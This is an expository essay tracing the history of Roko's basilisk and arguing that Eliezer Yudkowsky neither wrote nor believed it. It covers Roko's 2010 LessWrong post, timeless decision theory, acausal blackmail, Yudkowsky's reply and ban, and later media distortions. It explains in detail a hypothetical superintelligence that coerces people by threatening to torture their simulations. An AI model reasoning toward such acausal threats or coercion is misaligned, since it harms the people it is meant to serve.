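# The false attribution of Roko's basilisk to Eliezer Yudkowsky

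## What Roko posted in July 2010 and whose ideas he used

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a future superintelligent AI would have reason to punish people who foresaw it and did not help create it, especially those who had heard this argument. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog founded the year before by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Yudkowsky rejected the argument, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject, yet people often say that he came up with the argument or believes it.

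People tend to conflate four claims about Yudkowsky: that he wrote the argument (the authorship claim), that he thought the AI Roko described would really punish people (the belief claim), that he feared some variant of the argument might work, and that his theories supplied its premises. The authorship claim is false, but the claim about premises is largely true. It probably accounts for some of the confusion, since Roko used Yudkowsky's vocabulary and posted on Yudkowsky's site about an AI that Yudkowsky hoped to see built.

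### The theories behind the post

In 2010 anyone with a few points from other users' votes could publish on LessWrong without anyone's endorsement, but the site's most popular subjects still followed the interests of its founder, Yudkowsky. He had also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small, donation-funded research organisation that hoped to build a "Friendly AI", a superintelligent system that people could trust to pursue good ends on its own. The Institute's funding was a sensitive subject. On 22 July 2010, the day before he posted the basilisk, Roko posted *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. In the comments, one user suggested that Yudkowsky could have had the same impact while holding a day job, and Yudkowsky replied that he felt insulted. Another user understood that the Institute planned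 eventually to support at least ten full-time researchers.

A Friendly AI needs a goal, but people are unsure what they want and change their minds about what is right. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site sharply critical of LessWrong, reports in a 2021 version of its article *Roko's basilisk* that Yudkowsky has called CEV "obsolete as of 2004", but that people were still discussing it in 2010 as the plan for a Friendly AI.

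Roko also needed a theory of rational choice, and the background to it is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version on the wiki page about the basilisk that LessWrong put up in 2015, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does ($15 against $10, or $1 against nothing). Players who follow causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice physically causes, therefore both defect and get $1 each.

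If the opponent is an exact copy of oneself, both will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each for cooperating and $1 each for defecting, and cooperation is better. An agent that follows causal decision theory still defects, because it treats the copy's move as independent of its own. Under Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of every copy or accurate prediction of its own reasoning, so it cooperates with its copy. It can also cooperate with a different agent that follows TDT if each knows that the other does, even if the two never communicate and live in different centuries.

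That last feature seems to make acausal blackmail possible. This is a threat that is supposed to work without any contact, because the victim predicts what the blackmailer would do. LessWrong's page explains it with two agents, Alice and Bob, who exists later than she does. Bob's program makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will one day exist. She therefore knows his terms before he exists, and seems to have to pay.

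If Bob followed causal decision theory, the threat would be empty, because by the time he exists Alice has already made her decision, and punishing her would use up resources for nothing. Alice could see this in his code. If Bob follows TDT, he can reason differently. Alice's accurate model of him is in effect a copy of his code, so his decision and hers are correlated, much like the moves of the two copies in the dilemma. Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed after TDT, appears to allow the same reasoning. Most of the LessWrong users who answered Roko thought the blackmail would fail even under these theories.

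Roko was building on timeless decision theory (TDT), which was unfinished. RationalWiki notes that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on TDT leaves the formal statement of the algorithm for later, and in his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky looked forward to "a better worked-out version of TDT".

### The post of 23 July

Roko called his post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He had described the burden in a piece the day before, using an idea from public choice theory, the economic study of politics. He argued that someone who gives heavily to an efficient charity helps billions of strangers by a tiny amount each, but takes time and money from a few people close to them. The strangers don't notice, but friends, partners and family do, and they retaliate by thinking the giver weird or becoming colder towards them. Roko wrote that he had suffered this himself, and that believing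 only a select group understood the danger to the world made a person feel like a member of a cult.

The new post added a much worse penalty, in the passage that became famous. Roko began by supposing a "positive singularity", an intelligence explosion with a good outcome, that leaves a "singleton", a single superintelligent AI, acting on CEV. Such an AI would want to have come into existence as early as possible, because people it could have saved die every day (more than 150,000, according to RationalWiki).

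The AI cannot change the past to speed up its own creation, but people in the past can consider what it will do and may change their behavior as a result. For this reason, Roko wrote, the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks, the dangers that threaten humanity's survival, but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. Donors who expected this would give more, making a good singularity more likely. According to RationalWiki's account of the post, the AI might punish simulations of the donors. It would first simulate them to predict what they would do, then make the simulations suffer for it.

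A threat of this kind can move only people who foresee it, so in Roko's scenario those who had ignored existential risk altogether would wake up in "a world of fun and plenty". The same world would be "a living hell" for a large share of those who had tried to do something about the risk, "say, the least generous half". Getting scared and giving more would not help, since the AI would be even more likely to want to punish a person who was "thinking like that". According to LessWrong's page, this is because someone who has thought the argument through is more likely to be able to simulate the AI mentally, which the blackmail requires. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

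Roko wrote about a narrower group of targets than most popular versions do. They were potential donors who already knew about existential risk, which in 2010 roughly meant his own readers.

The "trick" in the post's title was to buy a lottery ticket as a way out. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a ticket wins in at least one branch. Roko reckoned that a buyer who had firmly resolved to give all the winnings to AI research would have kept their side of the bargain in every branch. The scheme also involved acausal deals with unfriendly AIs in other branches. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, Roko answered "sure".

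### What Roko was arguing for

Roko concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian to fulfill humanity's extrapolated wishes. He reasoned that if an AI designed to carry out human values would torture people who had tried to help, something was wrong with the design.

In the comments, one reader objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a bloodthirsty mob to the Institute's gates than more money. Roko agreed, and replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the Institute to replace CEV with a goal "that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". On 24 July he was still asking for a public promise on behalf of CEV that it would not use negative incentives in such a case.

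Many retellings make a logical error that turns this objection into an appeal for donations. Roko claimed that if we build a superintelligent AI that follows CEV, it will punish people who knew of the risks and gave too little. He could claim this without believing that we will or should build such an AI. He thought the punishment intolerable, so he argued against building the AI. The retellings keep his conditional claim but add that the AI is coming, and conclude that people should donate to avoid punishment. This also changes how the story reflects on Yudkowsky. Roko was a user of Yudkowsky's site attacking Yudkowsky's proposal, but the retold argument sounds like a threat made to raise money for Yudkowsky's Institute.

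The post does offer some support for reading it as a request for donations. Roko remarked that a reader might "give even more to x-risk" to escape punishment, and he offered the lottery ticket as protection, which makes sense only if the AI might get built anyway. He seems to have been both warning against a design and looking for protection in case the warning failed. But he followed the remark about giving more directly with one about attracting more punishment, which would be a strange way to solicit a donation.

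### Who contributed what

Roko wrote the post, so the claim that Yudkowsky wrote it is false. Even RationalWiki credits Roko as the first person to describe the idea in public, and the scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* lists the deleted post under his name in its references.

Yudkowsky came up with CEV and TDT. He had also argued on LessWrong that the many-worlds interpretation is obviously true and that an exact copy of a person is that person. Roko's scheme drew on both ideas, but Yudkowsky invented neither. The view about copies is why anyone might dread the torture of a simulation. RationalWiki traces it to 1990s debates on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology that Yudkowsky frequented. RationalWiki concludes that Yudkowsky and LessWrong do not hold the basilisk to be true but do advocate "almost all of the premises". That is fair,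 but it leaves out the crucial premise that an AI following CEV would choose to torture people, which Roko added himself.

On 2 February 2010 Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, had posted "The AI in a box boxes you", in which an AI's threat depends on the possibility that the person it is threatening is already one of its simulations. Roko did not use that step. Armstrong's "The Blackmail Equation", posted on 10 March, was closer to Roko's argument. By RationalWiki's account, it introduced acausal blackmail as an implication of TDT "as described by Yudkowsky" at a decision theory workshop the Institute had held. It is unclear from that phrase whether Yudkowsky had described the blackmail problem or just the theory. Either way, blackmail was a recognised puzzle for TDT four months before Roko wrote. On this description, neither of Armstrong's posts contains a benevolent AI that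 punishes its own lukewarm supporters.

RationalWiki goes further, asserting that Roko "did not originate" the basilisk and that by July 2010 "something like the basilisk was in active internal discussion at SIAI". If true, this would mean the idea began inside Yudkowsky's own organisation. The article has more than ninety footnotes but gives none for either statement. It then suggests that the idea may have come from a role-playing game in which one player, as a confined AI, tries to talk another into releasing it. The footnote for that suggestion cites a post from September 2013, which can show that players have tried such threats but is not evidence of where Roko's argument began.

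Roko wrote in the post that the idea had "severely worried" someone at the Institute, who had suffered bad nightmares over it and did not want to be named. There is no other evidence that anyone at the Institute had discussed the basilisk before he posted it. One person's worry is weak evidence of "active internal discussion". According to RationalWiki, Roko was an intern at the Institute at the time, so any discussion there may have started with him.

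The worried person later gave a milder account in a private message, which another LessWrong user passed on. They said their anxiety had been about TDT, acausal blackmail and simulations in general, "not 'the Basilisk' particularly". It came and went, partly during a visiting fellowship at the Institute in 2009–10, and never amounted to a breakdown. This account is anonymous, secondhand and many years late, but it fits Armstrong's posts, in which the general puzzle about blackmail is older than Roko's version.

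*Roko's Basilisk* (Felton, 2025), an article on the science news site IFLScience, wrongly attributes Roko's sentence about the nightmares to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had quoted the sentence at the top of his angry reply, and the article printed the quotation and the reply as one continuous statement by him.

### Where the name came from

Neither Yudkowsky nor Roko named the basilisk. The legendary basilisk is a reptile that kills with a glance, and the modern sense comes from "BLIT", a 1988 science fiction story by David Langford. According to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*, a man in the story called Robbo paints a "basilisk" on a wall as an act of terrorism. The image forces the viewer's mind to think thoughts it cannot think, and the viewer dies at once.

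A LessWrong user, jimrandomh, pointed out the likeness in a comment on Roko's original post. The comparison fit because the argument was supposed to endanger anyone who understood it. Information that can harm people by being known or spread is called an information hazard. For some months, LessWrong users mostly called the post "the Forbidden Post". According to RationalWiki, the phrase "Roko's basilisk" first appeared in a comment by cousin_it on 13 February 2011, and Google searches for it began to rise in late 2012.

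## Yudkowsky's reply, the deletion and the five-year ban

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in a comment under the post, then deleted the whole discussion and banned the subject. The claim that he believed in the basilisk rests mostly on the comment, the deletion and the ban. The page LessWrong put up in 2015 reproduces the comment.

### The comment

Yudkowsky began by quoting Roko's remark about someone's nightmares. He said he did not usually talk like this, and called Roko an idiot. He then told him in capitals not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might be considering blackmail, because only such thinking could give them a motive to carry it out.

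This instruction follows from how acausal blackmail is supposed to work. The threat can work only if the victim predicts the blackmailer accurately, as Alice does with Bob. If the victim has only a vague idea of the blackmailer, the blackmailer's decision doesn't affect what the victim expects, so punishing would achieve nothing. On this theory, a person who never works out the details is safe.

As a second defence, Yudkowsky wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". An equilibrium is a set of policies that nobody gains by abandoning. A blackmailer that accurately predicts these people will never give in has no reason to threaten them, just as kidnappers have little reason to target a family that never pays ransoms. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could yet prove this formally.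 He also didn't explain how to tell a threat from a hard bargain, which the policy requires.

Yudkowsky wanted to leave any worthwhile acausal trade to a Friendly AI. He added that such an AI would probably also cancel out the effects of anyone who had given in to real blackmail, so that no superintelligence would have a motive to try it. The Friendly AI in his comment protects people from blackmailers, whereas in Roko's scenario it was the blackmailer.

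Yudkowsky said he was banning the post so that it would not give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone "dumb enough to think about them in sufficient detail". He doubted that anyone that dumb knew enough to be at risk, and added, "I'm not sure I know the sufficient detail." He complained that people could be clever enough to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" and still not keep quiet about it. He ended by explaining to puzzled readers that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

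### Did he believe Roko's argument?

Those who say Yudkowsky took Roko's idea seriously can find some real evidence in this text. The strongest is the line about "a genuinely dangerous thought". He then said he was disheartened that people could be "clever enough to do that", which only makes sense if he counted Roko's idea among the dangerous ones. He also distinguished "true" from "imagined" blackmail, so he seems to have thought the true kind was possible. And he is unlikely to have used capitals, or asked readers to be "EXTREMELY CONSERVATIVE", about an idea he found merely silly.

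LessWrong users were still arguing about the comment in October 2015, when RobbBB posted *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. One commenter replied with a list of the most alarming lines and concluded that Yudkowsky had been "genuinely scared". The list opened with Roko's sentence about the nightmares, which the commenter mistook for Yudkowsky's, as IFLScience did ten years later. Another user corrected the commenter. Even the commenter did not claim that Yudkowsky had accepted Roko's argument as written, only that he had thought it plausible enough for someone to develop into a correct one.

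The claim that Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk is true only if he thought that an AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would punish people who gave too little. He wrote nothing of the kind, and his advice suggests that he did not believe it. He told readers to ignore the threat, which is what the AI punishes in Roko's scenario. If he had expected such an AI to punish people who knew about the risks and held back their money, the safe course would have been to tell readers to give more, and his own Institute would have received some of the donations. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he also said in the original discussion that it was just as reasonable to postulate an opposing AI as to postulate Roko's. If so, he was arguing against the scenario before he deleted it.

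Yudkowsky's handling of the danger is weaker evidence. He wrote a long public comment explaining what gives a blackmailer its motive, which was a poor way to protect readers from blackmail. A commenter replying to RobbBB's post agreed that Yudkowsky hadn't seemed to be "trying very hard to suppress information" and attributed the outburst to anger and haste, but fear can also make people act hastily.

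The 2010 comment therefore shows that Yudkowsky was worried about a class of ideas. He thought that reasoning in enough detail about a superintelligence might give it a motive for blackmail, and that Roko had been reckless to invite people to try it. In the comment he neither endorsed Roko's scenario nor plainly rejected it, and a reader who didn't know his views on Friendly AI could easily mistake his alarm for agreement.

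### The deletion notice

RationalWiki says that Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the comments "within four hours", apparently counting from his reply. He replaced them with a notice saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would be reason enough to shut the discussion down even if everything in it "failed to be true, which is hopefully the case". He told users to stop discussing the topic and warned that he would ban any further comments on it. He signed off with "KILLTHREAD", an expression from SL4, an older mailing list for the same kind of speculation.

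The word "hopefully" suggests that Yudkowsky was unsure. Neither a believer nor someone certain that the whole class of ideas was nonsense would have written it. The reason he put first, the harm to readers, does not depend on whether the argument works.

The notice did not say who had been harmed. Roko had mentioned one person's nightmares, and RationalWiki reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had made the AI more likely to punish them. LessWrong's page says that commenters broadly rejected the argument. Both accounts could be true if only a few readers were frightened.

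### Roko's departure

Yudkowsky banned the topic but does not appear to have banned Roko. RationalWiki says that Roko left the site after the reprimand and deleted all his posts and comments.

Roko came back briefly in December 2010 and wrote, in a discussion titled *Best career models for doing research?*, a line that many accounts of the affair repeat: "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." RationalWiki also quotes him as wishing he had never found the link that first led him to transhumanism, the movement to transform humans through technology. He regretted having acquired the tools to do himself so much potential harm through a moment's carelessness, and he put the probability involved at something like 1 in 500.

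Elsewhere in the same discussion, Roko said that what he had learned was not worth five years of his life. His summary of it resembled his July complaint about the burden on altruists. He wrote that most people are selfish, and that anyone who tries to help them bears all the costs, gets a tiny fraction of the benefits and will almost certainly fail anyway. By then he was also defending the secrecy that Yudkowsky had imposed on him, writing that the people who held the censored knowledge were right to think that releasing it would do harm on balance.

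### How the ban worked

For the next few years, moderators removed comments about the basilisk. According to RationalWiki, they occasionally swept through the site and left pages full of "comment deleted" marks. Other removals were harder to notice. One user commented on Roko's post and asked to be told if his comment crossed the line, so that he could edit it. Nobody answered. He grew suspicious, checked, and found that the comment was gone. "Even the people being censored don't know it", someone wrote in the December discussion. This may have been an unintended effect of the software, since LessWrong ran on code from Reddit, where people can still see their own comments after a moderator has removed them.

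The ban removed the objections to the argument along with the argument itself. RationalWiki says the deleted discussions were generally full of counterarguments, so people frightened of the basilisk lost the material most likely to reassure them.

The secrecy also made some people more afraid. In December 2010 one user recalled not taking the post seriously when it appeared, and becoming distressed only after learning that others had thought it serious enough to censor. The user blamed most of this distress on existing anxiety and depression, and above all on isolation. Another user had not read the post but was pleased that Yudkowsky had removed it, reasoning that he was the better decision theorist. Both users treated his reaction as evidence about the argument, as outsiders later did.

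Others thought the ban might be right even though the argument was wrong. One user considered real acausal blackmail extremely unlikely but was much more concerned about the distress the idea had already caused, which "might justify the censorship". Yudkowsky gave similar reasoning in his notice. A third group found the idea "just really silly" and could not see why anyone had bothered to delete it.

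### A protest by threat

These reactions come from the comments on *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, which a user called waitingforgodel posted on 10 December 2010. (Karma is the site's score for votes received.) Waitingforgodel had been helping the Singularity Institute, but wrote in September 2010 that its people had come to seem like "scary-cult-like-weirdos" because of how Yudkowsky had reacted to Roko.

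About seven weeks before the December post, waitingforgodel had publicly committed to raising the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% every time Yudkowsky censored something on the site. The plan was to email, and perhaps telephone, conservatives in support of a law that would supposedly make the first superintelligent AI less likely to be friendly. Yudkowsky then removed a post, and waitingforgodel claimed to have carried out the threat twenty minutes later.

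Waitingforgodel denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a $100 fine for driving without a seat belt, a standing rule with a known penalty. Most readers were appalled. One calculated that 0.0001% of the world's population was about 6,790 people, so if the estimate was right, waitingforgodel had killed that many on average "because someone deleted a blog post". Others noted that the figure left out everyone who might live in the future.

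By waitingforgodel's own account, Yudkowsky held that the only correct response was to ignore the threat. He went on moderating as before. He had given Roko's readers the same advice about blackmail in July, and his response to the threat suggests that he meant it.

### The case for discussing it openly

The more serious objection to the ban was that Roko had been pointing out a possible flaw in an AI design. The critic who replied to RobbBB's post in 2015 argued that LessWrong was the best place to examine such a flaw. If the argument was wrong, users could refute it, and if it was right, everyone who might build such an AI needed to know. Defenders of the ban answered that if the argument was right, publishing it put readers at risk of torture, so Roko should have raised it privately first. The critic replied that no private channel reached every future AI designer.

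RobbBB thought that if someone might be able to repair Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by shouting at Roko in public, and that if nobody could, continuing the ban was an ineffective way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards.

### What outsiders could see

People who went to LessWrong to learn about the affair found neither the post nor the replies that had rejected it. Copies of Roko's text survived elsewhere, and RationalWiki linked to one, along with screenshots of Yudkowsky's angry comment and his notice. But the post was dense and full of the site's jargon, and the people best able to explain it could not do so on their own site or easily say that they disagreed with it. Outsiders could see that the founder had reacted with alarm and that moderators were still deleting comments, so they would naturally infer that the people at LessWrong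 believed the argument. According to LessWrong's page, RationalWiki remained the main source of information about the incident for several years.

By November 2014 users were discussing the problem fairly openly. The webcomic xkcd had just mentioned the basilisk, and under a post called *Todays xkcd* one user suggested a page setting out what "we, you know, actually think about the basilisk idea", noting that RationalWiki's article was already at the top of Google's results. LessWrong published such a page the following year. On 5 October 2015, a little over five years after the ban began, RobbBB announced that it was no longer in effect, though moderators might still delete "particularly low-quality discussions".

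## How RationalWiki, Slate and later accounts told the story

Very few people who retold the story claimed that Yudkowsky had devised the argument. Far more often they implied that he believed it, or mentioned him so close to it that readers could infer that he did. RationalWiki's account, which began within months of the deletion, and a July 2014 article in the online magazine Slate did the most to shape the others.

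### RationalWiki's first passage

A few months after Yudkowsky deleted the post, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. LessWrong's page on the basilisk reproduces the paragraph. The editor had heard of an idea "so horrible" that it needed censoring, and wrote that knowing about it made it more likely to come true. The editor said that "Elizer Yudkwosky and the other great rationalist" [sic] were keeping everyone safe by deleting any post that contained the idea, and added, "Yes they really do believe that."

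The word "that" refers to the danger of knowing about the idea. The editor was roughly right about Yudkowsky, who had warned that thinking about blackmailers in detail might give them a motive. The editor did not claim that anyone accepted Roko's argument, and could hardly have done so without saying what the idea was. LessWrong's page says the editor had inferred that people on the site accepted it. That reads more into the editor's paragraph than it contains, though many readers probably took it the same way.

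The editor did not say that Yudkowsky came up with the idea either, but named only him and not Roko, so readers had nobody else to connect with it.

### RationalWiki's later articles

RationalWiki eventually gave the basilisk its own article. According to that article, *Roko's basilisk*, the editors wrote it because distressed LessWrong readers had begun emailing them for help with an idea that LessWrong refused to discuss. Much of the article is a list of reasons not to worry. RationalWiki did more than any other site to spread the story, but it was also one of the few places where frightened readers could find a rebuttal while the ban lasted.

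In the 2021 version, the editors reject the claim that Yudkowsky believes in the basilisk, writing that neither he nor LessWrong advocates it "as true" and quoting a denial from him. They do say that "some denizens of LessWrong" take the argument quite seriously. They credit Roko with the first public description but state, without support, that the idea was already circulating at the Singularity Institute. This moves its origin closer to Yudkowsky, though they do not name him as its source.

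The 2021 version of RationalWiki's general article, *LessWrong*, is less careful. It credits the basilisk to Roko but says that Yudkowsky "later claimed" it would not work in the way Roko had described. The phrase suggests that Yudkowsky first accepted the argument and then backed away from it, but he had told readers to ignore such threats in his first reply, before he deleted anything. The article also calls the affair the most prominent criticism of LessWrong, which helps explain why writers with other complaints about Yudkowsky so often bring it up.

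Yudkowsky's rejection of the argument was publicly available before Slate took up the story. The post *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), published on the community site MetaFilter on 15 June, shares whole sentences with RationalWiki's article and was almost certainly quoting it. It stated that Yudkowsky "considers the basilisk would not work" but would not explain why, because he did not think open discussion of acausal trade was provably safe.

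### The Slate article

Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" on 17 July 2014. The article opened by comparing the basilisk to internet urban legends such as Slender Man, and called it "an evil, godlike form of artificial intelligence".

Auerbach named Roko as the author. He was more exact about what Yudkowsky believed than many who later relied on his account. In a passage that LessWrong's page quotes, he wrote that Yudkowsky censored the topic because he thought the idea and the ideas behind it were dangerous, not "because he believes it exists or will exist". Auerbach explained why someone might think so. A person committed to timeless decision theory (TDT) makes this sort of trade more likely by thinking about it, so "the problem isn't with the Basilisk itself, but with you". This is a fair summary of the worry in Yudkowsky's 2010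 comment.

Other parts of the article undercut that disclaimer. Auerbach wrote that influential people "believe it" and that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the basilisk requires, which made it "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them. He did not say how many. He also passed on a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". A reader who had just seen Yudkowsky's furious reply to Roko, which the article quotes, would probably count him among the believers despite the disclaimer.

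Auerbach also described Roko as imagining a "somewhat malevolent" AI, whereas Roko's objection depended on the AI being designed to do good. Making the AI malevolent from the start removes Roko's criticism of Yudkowsky's proposal and leaves only a story about a dangerous AI that Yudkowsky forbids people to mention.

The article ends with a mock plea to "Almighty Eliezer", which puts Yudkowsky in the basilisk's place as the being who might punish the writer. The article denies that Yudkowsky came up with the basilisk, and its most careful sentence denies that he believed in it, but its tone and ending encourage readers to think he did.

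In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd introduced more people to Roko's basilisk. Comic number 1450 is about the AI-box experiment, a role-playing game with a confined AI, and mentions the basilisk only in its hover text. The comic added nothing to the case for or against Yudkowsky.

### From one person's nightmares to nervous breakdowns

Roko had mentioned one person at the Institute who was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. Within hours of replying to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice of harm to "at least some readers". The reference to more than one person therefore came from Yudkowsky, not the press.

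Neither man had written of a breakdown. Nitasha Tiku used the word in a July 2012 New York Observer article on New York's futurists, where she reported a rumour that LessWrong had removed the thread "after a reader had a nervous breakdown". Two years later Auerbach wrote in Slate that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them "to the point of breakdown". Unlike Tiku, Auerbach described several people who had come close to a breakdown, and he attributed the story to Yudkowsky instead of to rumour.

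Wikipedia's article on LessWrong later combined the stronger claims of both versions, stating for a time that Yudkowsky had banned the subject because, by his own account, it "caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns". A former Wikipedia administrator objected on LessWrong that none of the three sources cited for the claim supported it, and suspected that it came from the rumour in the Observer. Another user thought Slate's wording came fairly close to supporting it. The person whose nightmares began the story denied having had a breakdown.

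Wikipedia's editors have since dropped the claim. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* says instead that people later dismissed the reports of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential. But the old version had already spread to the blog The Daily Omnivore, which posted an article titled *Roko's Basilisk* on 26 November 2023. That article follows Wikipedia's almost word for word and says Yudkowsky reported that users had "nightmares and mental breakdowns".

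The exaggeration matters because it was attributed to Yudkowsky. A moderator who reports that a post has upset some readers may simply be looking after them, but one who reports that it has caused several mental breakdowns sounds as though he thinks the post has real power. Yudkowsky did claim that people had been harmed, though he never gave his evidence, but later writers attributed much stronger claims to him.

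### Bensinger's diagnosis

In October 2015, Rob Bensinger (RobbBB) argued in his post announcing the end of the ban that websites had been repeating one another without evidence. His main example was the claim that people use the basilisk to raise money. At the time, RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as "an argument used" to suggest that people should adopt certain beliefs about the singularity, "or even donate money to them". Bensinger pointed out that nobody ever gave an example of anyone doing this. He thought the claim had spread by "citogenesis", a joking term for how a statement gains authority as publications copy it from one another.

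Bensinger gave two examples of the result. The website Outer Places reported that "Roko is claiming that we should all be working to appease an omnipotent AI". Business Insider drew the moral that "you better help the robots make the world a better place", because otherwise they would kill you. Roko had argued against building the AI, so both had his purpose backwards. Both sites made the same mistake, but that doesn't prove that either copied it. Roko's post was hard to follow, and a writer who knew Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God for fear of hell, could have made the mistake alone. Bensinger thought the mistake came partly from the temptation to turn strange ideas into familiar religious ones.

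His argument about why the mistake mattered was stronger, since the mistake makes a blog's owner look like an extortionist because of something another person posted there. It was also hard to correct. RationalWiki's 2021 article still opens by saying that the basilisk suggests people should "financially support" the development of such ideas, although further down it says Roko was partly trying to point out a flaw in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

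### Were LessWrong users frightened?

LessWrong's page says that outside sources had offered no evidence, apart from the moderation itself, that the site's users took the basilisk seriously. It quotes Gwern, a well-known user, who found it funny that people confidently described the believers when they "don't know any such people". LessWrong was defending its own reputation, and even Gwern conceded that a few users seemed to take the idea very seriously.

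There is some evidence on the other side. RationalWiki's editors received emails from frightened readers, though they don't say how many. RationalWiki also quotes Michael Anissimov, formerly the Institute's advocacy director, as saying in 2013 that people were "foolish" not to take the basilisk idea seriously. He had left the Institute by then, and his remark is evidence only of his own view.

The best figures on anxiety about the basilisk come from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, which RationalWiki reports. Of the 1,606 people who answered the question "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?", 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no.

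About a fifth of the LessWrong users surveyed had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and more than half of those put it down to their general temperament. The idea had therefore troubled some users, but far too few to describe the community as terrified. RationalWiki concludes that the survey showed "non-negligible ongoing concern", but the question was whether people had ever felt anxious, so someone who had worried only briefly in 2010 would have answered yes. People also chose whether to take part, which could have pushed the figures in either direction. RationalWiki grants that this makes the result statistically invalid.

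The survey asked about anxiety, which people can feel without believing Roko's argument. RationalWiki describes people who suffered serious distress over the basilisk while being fairly sure it was silly. Even if every anxious respondent had accepted the argument, that would not have shown what Yudkowsky thought.

### After Musk and Grimes

The basilisk appeared in celebrity news in May 2018. The musician Grimes had put a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 music video, and Elon Musk contacted her after thinking of the same pun, which news sites then had to explain. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* credited Roko and associated Yudkowsky with the idea without attributing it to him. It reported that Yudkowsky was unhappy with the post, and presented the basilisk as a choice between helping to create it and risking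 the consequences.

Some later writers were careful. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on the network Freethought Blogs, credited the idea to Roko and described the AI as benevolent. It said the basilisk had become "basically a meme used to mock" LessWrong. Its author thought it was unclear how seriously people there had ever taken the idea, but wrote that Yudkowsky had certainly banned it.

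Others used the ban as evidence that Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk. On The Last Word on Nothing, a blog by science writers, one contributor wrote that "otherwise-credible people insist that the threat is real", described Yudkowsky scrubbing the site, and quoted his deletion notice. This makes him seem like one of those people. But in the notice he said he hoped everything in the discussion was false, which would be odd if he were insisting that the threat was real.

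By then the story had also appeared in fiction. In a 2018 episode of the comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer decides to work on an AI because "our digital overlords" will punish people who did not help them. The main character of Michael Blackbourn's novels *Roko's Basilisk* and *Roko's Labyrinth* is called Roko, and according to RationalWiki, Blackbourn based him on both Roko and Yudkowsky. A reader who took the novels as fact would think that the same man wrote the post and founded the movement.

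### The accounts of 2025 and 2026

Outright statements that Yudkowsky invented the basilisk are still hard to find in journalism and reference works. Slate, The Conversation, RationalWiki and Wikipedia all credit Roko, as does IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* of March 2025. Much more common errors are associating Yudkowsky with the idea and claiming that he believed it.

IFLScience nonetheless came close, accidentally, to crediting Yudkowsky with the basilisk when it attributed Roko's sentences about the nightmares to him. Those sentences are part of Roko's argument that people might take the threat of punishment seriously, so the article credits Roko with the idea but presents Yudkowsky as arguing for it.

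Wikipedia's editors made a smaller error with a similar effect. In Slate, Auerbach had described the singularity imagined by Yudkowsky and many of the site's users as the arrival of a mechanical God. The March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article applies his description to "the singularity and the basilisk". Auerbach was describing a hope for a godlike AI, and the addition changed this to reverence for the AI that tortures people. The editors had corrected the sentence by November.

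The same copy says that Ziz LaSota, who leads a small breakaway group connected with several killings, believes the basilisk is real. It quotes LaSota's fear of being tortured by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" for continuing to try to save the world. That is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for not trying hard enough. LaSota is a documented case of someone badly frightened by ideas of this kind, but LaSota's beliefs are not evidence of Yudkowsky's.

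Critics have also used the basilisk to attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The July 2026 blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes one such critic, Carl Brown. Brown calls the basilisk a "belief" that is "even more unhinged than it sounds" and says it comes from "the website of one of the authors". He repeats Slate's line about users close to breakdown but concedes that some people reject every version of the argument.

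Each part of Brown's description has some basis. Roko did post on Yudkowsky's website, and a few people have believed something like the basilisk. But together, in an attack on Yudkowsky's book, they suggest that the belief is his. Brown supports the point with a sentence about the ban that matches, word for word, one on the page LessWrong put up in 2015 to correct the story. The paragraph before it on that page says that LessWrong's users broadly rejected Roko's argument.

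## What Yudkowsky has said since, and whether it fits the record

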